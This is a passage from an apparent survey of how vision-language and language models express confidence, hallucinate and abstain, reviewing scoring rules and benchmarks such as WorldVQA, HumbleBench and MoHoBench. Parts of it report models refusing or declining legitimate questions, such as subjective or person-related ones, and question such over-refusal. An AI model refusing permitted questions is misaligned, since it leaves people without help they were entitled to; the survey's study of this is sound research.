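| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.80% | 30.00% | 31.20% | 43.64% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.80% | 58.67% | 2.53% | 60.21% |

Gemma hallucinated almost twice as often as Llama across all replies. Robertson and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's higher abstention rate, but Llama was also wrong less often when it did answer, so both coverage and selective risk contributed. The third factor, the share of wrong answers given confidently, is unknown because the benchmark does not record confidence. The overconfidence rate could therefore be anything up to 30.00% for Llama and 58.67% for Gemma.

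A match is a looser test than accuracy because the filter checks only how similar the reply is to the description. The filter agreed with human judges 79% of the time. A second check covered the three requested facts in replies that had passed the filter, and both models got slightly more than half of these wrong.

The benchmark's own accuracy score is 28.89% for Llama and 19.54% for Gemma. The scores differ because the benchmark gives an abstention one of the three available points. Without that credit, only correct facts would count, and both models would score between 18% and 19%.

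### Why accuracy rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that ordinary scoring encourages this kind of error. Accuracy gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess can only help. If a model has no idea which of four options is right, guessing on 100 such questions yields about 25 points and 75 errors, while abstaining yields no points. They prove that abstaining is never the best response under this scoring, whatever the model's beliefs about the answer.

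Of ten popular benchmarks checked, nine scored answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The proof depends only on how points are awarded, so it applies equally to questions about images.

This argument is half of a longer account of hallucination. A model first learns to predict text, and Kalai and colleagues show that this produces errors even if the text contains none. Some facts, such as birthdays, can't be worked out because they follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training. Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but developers who choose models by accuracy have a reason to reject that change.

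*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it abstains more, but its accuracy is slightly lower than o4-mini's.

They also ran an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, since some of the withheld answers were correct. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. The experiment does not test whether developers have rejected such methods for this reason.

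### A penalty that makes guessing unprofitable

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a threshold $t$, then giving one point for a correct answer, zero for an abstention and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. This is effective reliability with a penalty of $c = t/(1-t)$, except that the evaluator chooses the threshold first and calculates the penalty from it. The break-even point $c/(1+c)$ then equals $t$, so answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is greater than $t$. The penalty is 1 at $t = 0.5$, 3 at 0.75 and 9 at 0.9. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, which is a misprint.) With a threshold of 0.75, the expected score is −0.6 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right and 0.2 for one with an 80% chance.

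Other versions of the rule lead to the same decisions. An evaluator can give $t$ points for an abstention and none for a wrong answer, which is probably easier to explain. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, answering scores better on average only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives $1-t$ for a correct answer and $-t$ for a wrong one, which are the original rule's scores multiplied by $1-t$.

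The three models with an overconfidence rate of 5% score differently under the penalty. The table shows their average score per question, counting hedged answers as answers.

| Model | Accuracy | $t = 0.5$ | $t = 0.75$ | $t = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 94% | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Quiet | 14% | 0.08 | −0.04 | −0.40 |
| Hedging | 60% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |

The hedging model scores higher than the quiet one on accuracy and at a threshold of 0.5, but lower at the higher thresholds. At 0.75, using no model would be slightly better than using the quiet one.

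Kalai and colleagues want the scoring rule to appear in the question, an approach they call an open rubric. They point out in their 2026 paper that the right threshold depends on the use, because inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of a lift. If the rule is hidden, a model has no stated threshold to follow, and a level of caution that suits one threshold will score worse at another. Some human exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have announced their penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues would also rather change the scoring of well-known benchmarks than add more specialised tests for hallucination, because developers focus most on the well-known ones.

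### Objections to the penalty

An incentive works only if the model can estimate its chance of being right and acts on the estimate. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on twelve versions of four open text models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, all twelve scored worse than if they had abstained every time. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so abstention depended on the wording and very little on the threshold.

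Larger models may do better. Moon notes that the four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' study abstained more at higher thresholds, although at 0.75 and 0.9 they too scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. These results are evidence against stating a threshold as a quick fix, but weaker evidence against using it as a test, since such a test should give low scores to models that ignore the threshold.

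The scoring also has only three outcomes, which Kalai and colleagues accept is too few. A small slip scores the same as a dangerous invention, and a hedged error scores the same as a confident one. The hedging model therefore gets −3.00 at the strictest threshold even if its hedges warn users perfectly. It would score 0.15 if the evaluator counted its hedged answers as abstentions and all its correct answers were confident. Kalai and colleagues argue that three outcomes are still better than two, which seems right.

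Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* reports a commercial objection from Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield. Xing argues that users would quickly abandon a chatbot that admitted ignorance in even 30% of its replies, and that estimating uncertainty could make each reply much more expensive. The 30% is an illustration, not a measured threshold. Still, the worry about too many abstentions is reasonable, because GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions on KGHaluBench, though these were often obscure.

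OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, argues that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, and that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain. Xing does not dispute that models can abstain, and the argument does not show that customers would accept it. An adjustable confidence threshold is a better reply to Xing. Someone who wants a best guess could set it to zero, and someone reading a medicine label could set it high. The threshold would not reduce the cost of estimating uncertainty.

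### How confident wording affects readers

The case for counting confident errors separately depends on readers being less likely to catch them. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this with 800 people in *Critical or Compliant?*. Each person saw one picture, a short scenario and a model's explanation of whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some explanations were sound. In others, the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They also varied the tone, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in hedged explanations and "definitely" and "without doubt" in confident ones.

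| Tone | Participants who reported an error | Trust in the model (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 2.70 |

People reported fewer errors when the tone was confident, but their trust in the model barely changed. Earlier studies that Park and colleagues cite had found that confident wording raises trust. Here it seems only to have made people less critical.

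The percentages probably include the sound explanations. Participants reported errors in 39% to 69% of the flawed explanations, depending on the type of error, and in 15.5% of the sound ones. An average over the flawed ones alone would be well above 50%. Part of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms. But the drop was largest for explanations with a missing step, so confident wording probably did cause participants to miss some real errors.

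Readers also miss many errors whatever the tone. Participants did not report about a third of the explanations with invented details, even though the researchers asked them directly whether the reasoning contained an error. People who missed a flaw trusted the model almost as much as people who read a sound explanation (average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23), while those who noticed it gave an average of 1.99. The gap between hedged and confident wording was only ten points, so the hedging model's 350 hedged errors could still do harm.

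The study used moral judgments, where people may disagree about what counts as an error, and it did not measure whether anyone acted on a bad answer. It also varied wording, which can differ from a confidence score. A model might write "clearly" before an answer it gave a low token probability. If the answer is wrong, an evaluator using token probabilities would count it as hedged, but the reader would see a confident error. Park and colleagues found words of certainty in about 35% to 50% of the outputs of six VLMs, and hedges in 24% to 48%.

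### What to report with the rate

The table lists the figures that a reader needs to interpret an overconfidence rate, with values from the earlier example of 1,000 questions.

| Figure | Value in the example | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Count and denominator | 190 of 1,000 responses | Whether the rate covers all responses or only some |
| Source of the confidence score, and cut-off | For instance, stated confidence above 80% | What "confident" means |
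| Coverage | 83% | Whether the model answers often enough to be useful |
| Selective risk | 37.3% | How reliable its answers are |
| Wrong answers given confidently | 61.3% | How many errors come without a warning |
| Correct answers given confidently | 90.4% | Whether a hedge helps to identify an error |
| Rate by type of question | 15% of 800 answerable, 35% of 200 unanswerable | How the rate would change with another mix |
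| 95% interval | About 17% to 21% | How much of a difference could be chance |
| Accuracy on withheld answers | Not measured | How many correct answers the abstentions cost |

Readers can calculate the overall overconfidence rate from coverage, selective risk and the share of wrong answers given confidently, so they can check the arithmetic of any study that reports all three. But these figures don't show how many correct answers were lost to abstention. In the example, the model could have answered anywhere from 0 to all 80 of the over-abstained questions correctly, and its overconfidence rate would still be 19%.

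## Surveys of confidence on questions that have an answer

Most surveys of confidence in VLMs use ordinary benchmarks, in which every question has an answer. Models rarely abstain on these questions, so coverage has little effect on the overconfidence rate. Many surveys report calibration error rather than the overconfidence rate, but their figures sometimes put limits on that rate. The tested models date from 2023 to 2026, and results for one generation may not hold for the next.

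Later researchers cite an early study of stated confidence in VLMs, by Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), as evidence of overconfidence. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* that the first studies of this kind mostly used small datasets or questions about objects, and they test a wider range of tasks.

### Calibration on general benchmarks

Xuan and colleagues asked ten VLMs from 2024 and 2025 to reason step by step and state their confidence. The tasks included university-level exam questions (MMMU-Pro), short factual questions about pictures (Visual SimpleQA), questions about videos, and maths problems with diagrams (MathVision and MathVista). The table gives accuracy and then ECE for six of the models.

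| Model | MMMU-Pro | Visual SimpleQA | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (2025) | 73.7%, 0.047 | 73.6%, 0.085 | 56.0%, 0.111 |
| o4-mini (2025) | 68.7%, 0.174 | 66.5%, 0.069 | 52.4%, 0.327 |
| o1 (2024) | 70.4%, 0.245 | 70.6%, 0.145 | 51.0%, 0.447 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 65.0%, 0.321 | 67.1%, 0.275 | 43.0%, 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (2025) | 53.8%, 0.392 | 49.6%, 0.371 | 40.8%, 0.580 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 38.7%, 0.496 | 32.2%, 0.252 | 24.9%, 0.660 |

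A model that gave 100% confidence to every answer would have an ECE equal to its error rate. GPT-4.1's error rate on MathVision was 0.57, and its ECE was 0.535. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 96%.

This also means that an accurate model can look well calibrated just by assigning high confidence to every answer. Comparing models with similar accuracy is fairer. On MMMU-Pro, o3 was only three points more accurate than o1, but o3's ECE was about a fifth of o1's.

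Xuan and colleagues link this difference to "thinking with images": o3 and o4-mini use the image during their reasoning, while o1 reasons mainly in text. That may be right, but o3 and o4-mini probably differ from o1 in other ways too. o4-mini was also much worse calibrated than o3 on maths.

A model's calibration can differ depending on whether it sees the same problem as an image or as text. Xuan and colleagues tested this with pairs such as a graph of a function and its equation. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.431 with images and 0.200 with text, and GPT-4.1 had 0.216 and 0.131. Some of the gap probably reflects accuracy, because the text versions of the maths problems were easier for the models. The exception was o3, which had a lower ECE with images (0.037) than with text (0.081).

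### A model that was less sure than it should have been

*VMMU* (Dang, Vo and colleagues, 2025) tested VLMs on 2,548 Vietnamese multiple-choice questions about school subjects, driving rules and visual puzzles. Each question was a single image containing the text, the options and a diagram or photograph. In a second round, the researchers asked four models from 2025 how likely each chosen option was to be right.

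| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Difference | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 51.6% | 96.8% | +45.2 points | 0.482 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.3% | 93.2% | +21.9 points | 0.338 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.6% | 76.1% | +25.5 points | 0.285 |
| o3 | 74.0% | 56.7% | −17.3 points | 0.177 |

These averages set a lower limit on GPT-4.1's overconfidence rate. Suppose the cut-off for "confident" is 80%. Every answer below it falls more than 20 points short of full confidence, but the average shortfall was 3.2 points, so at most 16.2% of the answers were below the cut-off. GPT-4.1 got 48.4% of the questions wrong. Even if all of its unsure answers were wrong, at least 32% of its responses were overconfident errors.

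The best-calibrated model, o3, was underconfident. Its accuracy was 17.3 points higher than its average confidence, which accounts for nearly all of its ECE. A user who discarded answers with confidence below 80% would probably lose many correct ones. The study does not report AUROC for any model, so it is unclear whether o3's low-confidence answers were mainly the wrong ones.

Dang, Vo and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more cautious and better calibrated than others, but they report confidence for only one reasoning model, o3. The other survey included three reasoning models that work mainly in text, and their ECE on MMMU-Pro ranged from 0.245 to 0.433, so reasoning before answering does not guarantee good calibration.

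### Overconfident and over-cautious answers

ECE mixes overconfidence and excessive caution, but Ding and colleagues count them separately. They ask the model whether it is certain or uncertain, so they don't need a numerical cut-off. Their overconfidence rate is the share of all responses that are wrong and certain. Their "conservativeness" rate is the share that are correct but uncertain, so it doesn't measure abstention.

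Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025), DeepSeek-VL2 (2024) and LLaVA-1.5 (2023) were tested on 500 or 550 questions from each of three benchmarks. The benchmarks were Visual7W, which has simple questions about everyday scenes; Dyn-VQA, which has questions that need outside knowledge and several steps of reasoning; and MMMU-Pro. The table gives the overconfidence rate, then the conservativeness rate, for Qwen2.5-VL.

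| How the researchers asked | Dyn-VQA | Visual7W | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together with the answer | 13.5%, 10.2% | 32.6%, 9.0% | 37.6%, 13.3% |
| Together, after step-by-step reasoning | 13.9%, 7.9% | 25.8%, 13.4% | 20.6%, 11.3% |
| Together, with a threat of punishment for certain errors | 20.8%, 8.0% | 36.6%, 8.2% | 38.7%, 11.3% |
| In a second round | 67.1%, 0.2% | 43.2%, 1.8% | 36.9%, 7.0% |

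On Dyn-VQA, asking the same model for its confidence in a second round, after it had answered, raised the overconfidence rate from 13.5% to 67.1% on the same questions. Ding and colleagues suggest that a model tends to affirm its earlier answer when it sees that answer in the conversation. The effect was smaller on Visual7W and absent on MMMU-Pro, so it depends on the questions. Still, the fivefold difference on Dyn-VQA is larger than most differences between models.

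Ding and colleagues also report alignment, the share of responses that are neither overconfident nor over-cautious. For LLaVA-1.5 on Dyn-VQA, alignment was 53% when confidence was stated alongside the answer and 90% when it was measured by agreement among repeated answers. That 90% is no better than doubting every answer, because about 90% of the model's answers were wrong. LLaVA-1.5 did doubt every answer when the researchers told it that its answer seemed wrong, and its alignment was also 90%. On Visual7W, agreement did better than doubting every answer, with an alignment of 71% against 58%.

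### Confidence in naming what a picture shows

A model can go wrong on an exam question at several points, from reading a diagram to doing the arithmetic. *WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests only whether a model can name what it sees. Its 3,500 questions cover nine categories, including nature, architecture, products, brands and sports. Answers must be specific, so "dog" is wrong for a picture of a Bichon Frise. The images contain no labels or watermarks that would give the answer away, and the researchers removed any that closely matched images in two large public collections that developers often use for training.

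To make the benchmark hard, they also ran five leading models on the candidate questions, discarded every question that all five answered correctly, and then removed some of the other easy ones. For 28% of the remaining questions, none of the five models had the right answer. A human reviewer rechecked these to make sure they were hard because they required rare knowledge, not because the pictures were unclear.

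A judge model graded the answers, and its grades matched those of human graders on 157 of 160 sampled responses. The table gives results for six of the sixteen models. The share of wrong answers is derived from the study's accuracy and abstention figures.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Wrong among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 47.4% | 52.0% | 0.6% | 52.3% |
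| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 46.3% | 51.6% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 36.8% | 59.8% | 3.4% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 28.0% | 66.6% | 5.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.1 (2025) | 24.5% | 59.2% | 16.3% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (2025) | 23.5% | 76.5% | 0.0% | 76.5% |

These figures exclude questions about well-known people because the commercial models refused to answer so many of them. Zhou and colleagues attribute the refusals to privacy and safety rules.

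GPT-5.1 was less accurate than its successor GPT-5.2 but gave fewer wrong answers, because it abstained three times as often. Zhou and colleagues describe GPT-5.1 as a conservative model that answers only when certain. That description seems too generous, since the model answered 84% of the questions and got 71% of those wrong.

The researchers also asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. According to The Decoder's *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent*, Gemini 3 Pro gave at least 95% in over 85% of cases. If that covers the same questions as the accuracy figure, the overconfidence rate has clear limits. At most 47.4% of the responses can be both confident and correct, so at least 38% of all responses were wrong with a confidence of 95% or more. The upper limit is 52%, the share of all responses that were wrong. (The match is not exact, because the confidence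 scores seem to include the questions about people.)

Every model was overconfident. Kimi's *Introducing WorldVQA* reports that Kimi K2.5 had the lowest ECE, at 0.379, and that most models stated 90% to 100% confidence in the majority of their answers. For Kimi K2.5, a ten-point increase in stated confidence went with an increase of only about 5.5 points in accuracy (a slope of 0.55).

Gemini 3 Pro is a reasoning model, like o3, so its results are more evidence that reasoning does not prevent overconfidence. The tasks may explain part of the contrast with o3, because a model can check a calculation by redoing it but can't use reasoning to work out the name of a beetle it never learned.

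WorldVQA probably overstates how often these models are confidently wrong in ordinary use, because it leaves out the pictures that all five screening models recognised. The strict grading adds to this by marking answers wrong when they give a general term such as "flower" instead of the species, as models often did. A model that is 99% sure it sees a flower may be correct. Moonshot AI ran the study and also develops Kimi, so Kimi K2.5's lead in calibration needs independent confirmation.

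### How the choice of questions moves the rate

Zhang compares confident errors on three benchmarks that other researchers often use to study hallucination. He looks only at the questions on which blurring the relevant part of the image changes the model's next-token probabilities least, as measured by this index:

$$\text{VSI} = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x, q)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid x, q)}{p(y \mid x_{\text{blur}}, q)}.$$

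VSI stands for visual sensitivity index, $x$ is the image, $q$ is the question and $y$ ranges over possible next tokens. The index is zero if blurring changes nothing. If blurring lowers the probability of "yes" from 90% to 80% and raises that of "no" from 10% to 20%, the index is about 0.04. Zhang calls a response insensitive if its index is below 0.05, so this response would still count as insensitive.

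Zhang tested LLaVA-1.5 (2023), LLaVA-NeXT and Idefics3 (both 2024), and two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and one of Qwen3-VL (all 2025). Between 40% and 97% of responses were insensitive, depending on the model and the benchmark. When he blurred the whole image in a test of 200 questions, only 6% of Qwen3-VL's responses were insensitive, so the higher rates do not mean that the models ignored the pictures.

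For each model, Zhang then took the 20% of questions with the lowest index and counted the confident errors among them. He used the highest token probability as the confidence score and applied his median cut-off.

| Benchmark | What it asks | Accuracy on the whole benchmark | Confident errors in the least sensitive fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Whether a named object is in the picture (yes or no) | 74–89% | 5–15% |
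| MMVP | Basic visual details in pairs of images that a widely used vision encoder barely tells apart | 51–75% | 10–25% |
| HallusionBench | Questions about charts, diagrams and illusions that tempt a model to answer from memory | 42–74% | 25–30% for most models |

Difficulty could explain much of this pattern. With a median cut-off, about half of all answers count as confident, so if confidence were unrelated to correctness, about half of the errors would be confident too. Half of the overall error rate is 6–13% on POPE, 13–25% on MMVP and 13–29% on HallusionBench, which is close to what Zhang found. The comparison is rough because the error rates cover the whole benchmark, but the confidence scores did separate right from wrong answers poorly on HallusionBench, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.61.

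The samples are also small. HallusionBench gave only 81 to 179 usable answers per model, so a fifth is 16 to 36 answers, and a rate of 25% may represent as few as four errors. Zhang had to discard 67% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's output on POPE because it repeated a meaningless token. Dropping these replies is sensible for studying vision, but a user would still have received them.

The overconfidence rate also depends on the answer format. A model that ignored the picture, guessed at random and always stated 95% confidence would have a rate of 50% on yes/no questions like those in POPE, 90% on MMMU-Pro questions with ten options and nearly 100% on WorldVQA, where it has to produce a name. A rate of 30% would therefore be a much worse result on POPE than on WorldVQA.

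Common answers have a similar effect. A model that always answers "yes" with 95% confidence has an overconfidence rate of 20% if "yes" is correct for four out of five questions, but 80% if "no" is correct for four out of five. Neither rate measures how well the model interprets images. Evaluators can reduce this problem by balancing the number of questions with each correct answer, and can detect it by reporting the rate separately for each correct answer.

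Zhang's index sometimes finds errors that confidence scores miss. In 11 cases, three models gave confident wrong answers that barely changed when he blurred the relevant region. But the index is unreliable as a general warning signal. Token probability alone best separated right from wrong answers in 10 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, and the index was part of the best signal in the other 8.

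### Confident errors on brain scans

*Confident but Unreliable*, an audit of six VLMs on brain scans, reports an overconfidence rate directly. The researchers showed each model single slices from scans of 250 people and asked multiple-choice questions about the type of scan, the viewing plane, whether the image showed a brain, whether a tumour was visible and which side it was on. The models stated a confidence with each answer. The overconfidence rate is the share of answered questions that a model got wrong with a stated confidence of 80% or above. Every model answered at least 99.6% of the questions, so the rate would be almost the same as a share of all questions.

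| Model | Accuracy | Overconfidence rate | Wrong answers given confidently | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B (2024) | 56.7% | 42.6% | 98% | 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B (2025) | 51.4% | 35.7% | 73% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 56.3% | 36.0% | 82% | 81.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B (2025) | 53.1% | 46.2% | 99% | 92.2% |
| MedGemma-4B (2025) | 57.1% | 42.8% | 100% | 94.9% |
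| Gemma-4-12B (2026) | 67.0% | 33.0% | 100% | 96.8% |

The share of wrong answers given confidently can be calculated from the two columns before it. It is 98% or more for four of the six models, so nearly all their errors passed the confidence cut-off. Gemma-4-12B has the lowest overconfidence rate only because it makes the fewest errors. Its accuracy and ECE of 0.307 imply that its average confidence was at most about 98% when it was right, compared with 96.8% when it was wrong. That difference is too small for a doctor to use to spot the errors.

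MedGemma-4B, a version of Gemma-3-4B with further training on medical data, was better at detecting tumours but still overconfident. Its overconfidence rate was slightly lower than Gemma-3-4B's, but its average confidence when wrong was higher.

The audit also included 70 control images that showed no brain, either photographs of other things or random noise, which the models should have declined to interpret. Gemma-4-12B declined 75% of the time, Gemma-3-4B 74%, MedGemma-4B 50% and Qwen2.5-VL-3B 37%. Because there were so few images, the researchers treat these figures as descriptive.

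In 3% to 13% of free-text replies, the models reported findings that the image did not support. InternVL2.5-8B had the lowest rate of these hallucinations, but 43% of its multiple-choice answers were overconfident errors. Many of those errors were about the type of scan or the viewing plane, so they would not count as hallucinated findings.

The overall accuracy figures can mislead because about 79% of the slices with tumour labels showed no tumour, so always answering "no" would have scored well on that question. No model did much better than chance at identifying which side a tumour was on. Radiologists normally look at many slices, and models might also do better with more of them. Having too few slices would not justify the models' confidence scores, though, because a model should give a low score when it sees too little to answer.

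### Larger models and corrected scores

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tests whether larger models are less overconfident. It combines three sets of questions about medical images, most of them from radiology, and measures a model's confidence by how much its 20 answers to each question agree.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Difference |
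|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B (2025) | 56.2% | 86.0% | 29.8 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) | 60.5% | 94.3% | 33.8 points |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (2025) | 65.1% | 95.4% | 30.4 points |
| InternVL3-2B (2025) | 55.4% | 77.4% | 22.0 points |
| InternVL3-8B (2025) | 61.8% | 81.1% | 19.2 points |
| InternVL3-38B (2025) | 54.9% | 76.7% | 21.8 points |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B (2024) | 43.4% | 64.0% | 20.6 points |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B (2024) | 47.2% | 75.1% | 27.9 points |

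From the smallest to the largest Qwen3-VL model, accuracy rose by 9 points and confidence by about the same amount, so the gap between them barely changed. Byun and colleagues made 15 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model of the same family, some on all questions and some on one type. The larger model was better calibrated in 8 of them and worse in 7. These models have 2 to 38 billion parameters, so the result may not extend to the largest commercial ones.

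The gap was larger for open questions than for those with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no. This may be because a short list of options gives a model fewer ways to be wrong.

Changing the prompt did not consistently help either. Platt scaling was much more effective. It fits a curve to answers that people have already marked right or wrong, then uses the curve to convert each confidence score into a better-calibrated one. For open questions, it reduced the average ECE of stated confidence from 0.419 to 0.042 in the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. AUROC did not change, because the curve keeps the scores in the same order.

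To change the order, Byun and colleagues add a second signal that estimates whether the answer depends on the image. Detectors of this kind compare a model's output before and after the image is changed, much as Zhang's index does. An answer with high confidence but little connection to the image then gets a lower score. The researchers call the method hallucination-aware calibration.

It raised AUROC by an average of 5.3 percentage points across all eight models, and by 10.1 points for stated confidence on open questions. On those questions, InternVL3-8B improved from 0.614 to 0.742. This is a useful gain, but a score with an AUROC of 0.742 would still rank a wrong answer above a correct one about a quarter of the time.

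The benefit was smaller and less consistent on questions with fixed answers. For LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the AUROC of the agreement scores was 0.598 before the correction and 0.597 after. Byun and colleagues got better results on these questions by replacing the hallucination signal with the difference between the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no".

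## Benchmarks of questions that cannot be answered

An evaluator can measure justified abstention only if some questions have no answer. A question may be unanswerable because the image is too blurred or lacks the needed information, or because every option is wrong. Benchmarks differ in which kinds they include and in how they prompt models, and the rates at which models decline range from almost zero to about 95%.

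### Poor photographs and mismatched questions

Some unanswerable questions arise naturally, as in VizWiz, a 2018 collection of photographs taken by people with visual impairments, who cannot easily check whether the thing they are asking about is in focus or in the frame. He and Chen (2026) note in *From Knowing to Abstaining* that these pictures often have the faults of real photography, whereas most later benchmarks create the problem artificially. VizWiz tests whether a model can tell that a photograph lacks the evidence needed to answer a question, which matters a great deal to someone who can't see the picture.

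*Dr. No* (2026) describes MM-UPD, a multiple-choice benchmark with three artificial problems. In absent answer detection, the correct option is missing. In incompatible answer set detection, the options don't fit the question. In incompatible visual question detection, the question doesn't fit the image. Only the last makes the question itself unanswerable, while the other two test whether a model will reject a bad set of options.

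### Is "none of the above" an abstention?

*Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents HumbleBench, a set of 22,831 questions about photographs. Each question has four specific options and "None of the above". GPT-4 Turbo wrote the questions from detailed descriptions of the photographs. Human reviewers then deleted 45% of the questions and corrected another 11%.

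Tong and colleagues tested 19 open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They also ran a stress test in which they deleted the correct option from every question that had one, so that "None of the above" was always right. The table shows accuracy for five of the models.

| Model | Objects | Relations | Attributes | All questions | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking (9B) | 69.3% | 71.3% | 79.2% | 73.5% | 0.06% |
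| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 67.8% | 70.4% | 77.8% | 72.2% | 28.9% |
| Molmo-D (7B) | 61.5% | 65.3% | 74.4% | 67.3% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Next (7B) | 61.0% | 61.6% | 72.5% | 65.3% | 0% |
| Cambrian (8B) | 49.4% | 53.2% | 63.3% | 55.6% | 60.7% |

All 19 models did best on questions about attributes such as colour and material. Accuracy on HumbleBench's ordinary questions is a poor guide to whether a model will reject false options. GLM-4.1V-Thinking had the highest accuracy on the ordinary questions but chose "None of the above" on only about 14 of the 22,831 stress-test questions. Cambrian had the lowest ordinary accuracy but did best on the stress test, perhaps because it readily chooses "None of the above".

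Tong and colleagues compare the stress-test results with a random-guessing rate of 20%. But deleting an option leaves four, so the guessing rate for those questions is 25%, and Qwen2.5-VL's 28.9% is barely above it.

They describe choosing "None of the above" as a form of abstention, but it can be a correct answer. Suppose the women on the beach are playing soccer and the options are tennis, volleyball, cricket and rugby. "None of the above" is then correct because all four options are false, and a model must use what the photo shows to rule them out. "I cannot tell from the photo" rules out none of the options and would be an over-abstention here.

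Choosing "None of the above" is an answer, rather than an abstention, if the question could still be answered from the picture with the options removed. By this test, it is an answer in HumbleBench's ordinary questions and in MM-UPD's absent answer detection. UNK-VQA, another benchmark that *Dr. No* uses, includes an option labelled "Unanswerable", and choosing that is an abstention.

Whether an evaluator counts "None of the above" as an answer or as an abstention affects the statistics. If the option is correct for 200 of 1,000 questions, a perfect model has 100% coverage in the first case and 80% in the second. A model that wrongly chooses it with 95% confidence makes an overconfident error in the first case and an over-abstention in the second.

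The two are still worth studying together because both require the model to reject a plausible wrong answer. HumbleBench doesn't show whether a model that can do one can also do the other.

### Questions that the picture cannot settle

For *MoHoBench*, Zhu, Duan and colleagues had four VLMs write questions that could not be answered from a given picture. The benchmark has 12,158 questions about 2,334 images. The examples below come from a photograph of elephants near water. The refusal rates are averages across five models on a sample of 1,000 questions.

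| Type | Example, shortened | Questions | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs outside context | Why are the elephants gathering near the water? | 3,122 | 30.4% |
| False premise | How do they keep warm in the snow? | 2,623 | 66.6% |
| Subjective or philosophical | Does the photo evoke the connectedness of living beings? | 3,983 | 3.5% |
| Vague | What colour is the thing behind them? | 2,430 | 12.2% |

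On average, the 28 models refused to answer 21.3% of the benchmark's questions, with rates ranging from 7.4% for QVQ-72B to 55.3% for Llama-3.2-90B, two open models of similar size. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation in refusal rate among the models whose size was known. The longer version, *MoHoBench* (2025), lists 14 of the 28 models as versions of InternVL2.5, so the average depends heavily on one family.

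The selection of questions also lowers the rate. Zhu and colleagues first gave the candidate questions to five strong models and kept only those that at least three tried to answer, so in that round the models declined at most 40% of the surviving questions on average, however many of the discarded ones they declined. The 21.3% therefore applies to difficult questions, not to unanswerable questions in general.

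It is also debatable whether a model should decline all of these questions. Someone who asks whether a photo evokes the connectedness of living beings probably wants to discuss it, so a refusal would be a poor reply. Such subjective questions make up a third of the benchmark. Weighting the rates in the table by the number of questions gives an overall refusal rate of about 26%, or about 37% without the subjective questions.

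The 3.5% average rate for subjective questions also conflicts with another of the study's results. Zhu and colleagues write that Llama-3.2-90B, one of the five models in that average, declined more than 30% of these questions. Even if the other four never declined, the average would be above 6%.

Questions with false premises raise the same issue as "None of the above". The judge model, which agreed with human annotators on 91% of responses, classifies a reply such as "The image does not depict snow" as a refusal, even though it correctly describes the picture and is arguably the best possible answer.

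An appropriate refusal can still be unhelpful. Zhu and colleagues had another judge model rate models' reasons for declining, and the average rating was 6.09 out of 10. Llama-3.2-90B, which declined most often, had the lowest ratings for both its reasons and its general helpfulness.

### How MM-AQA alters the evidence

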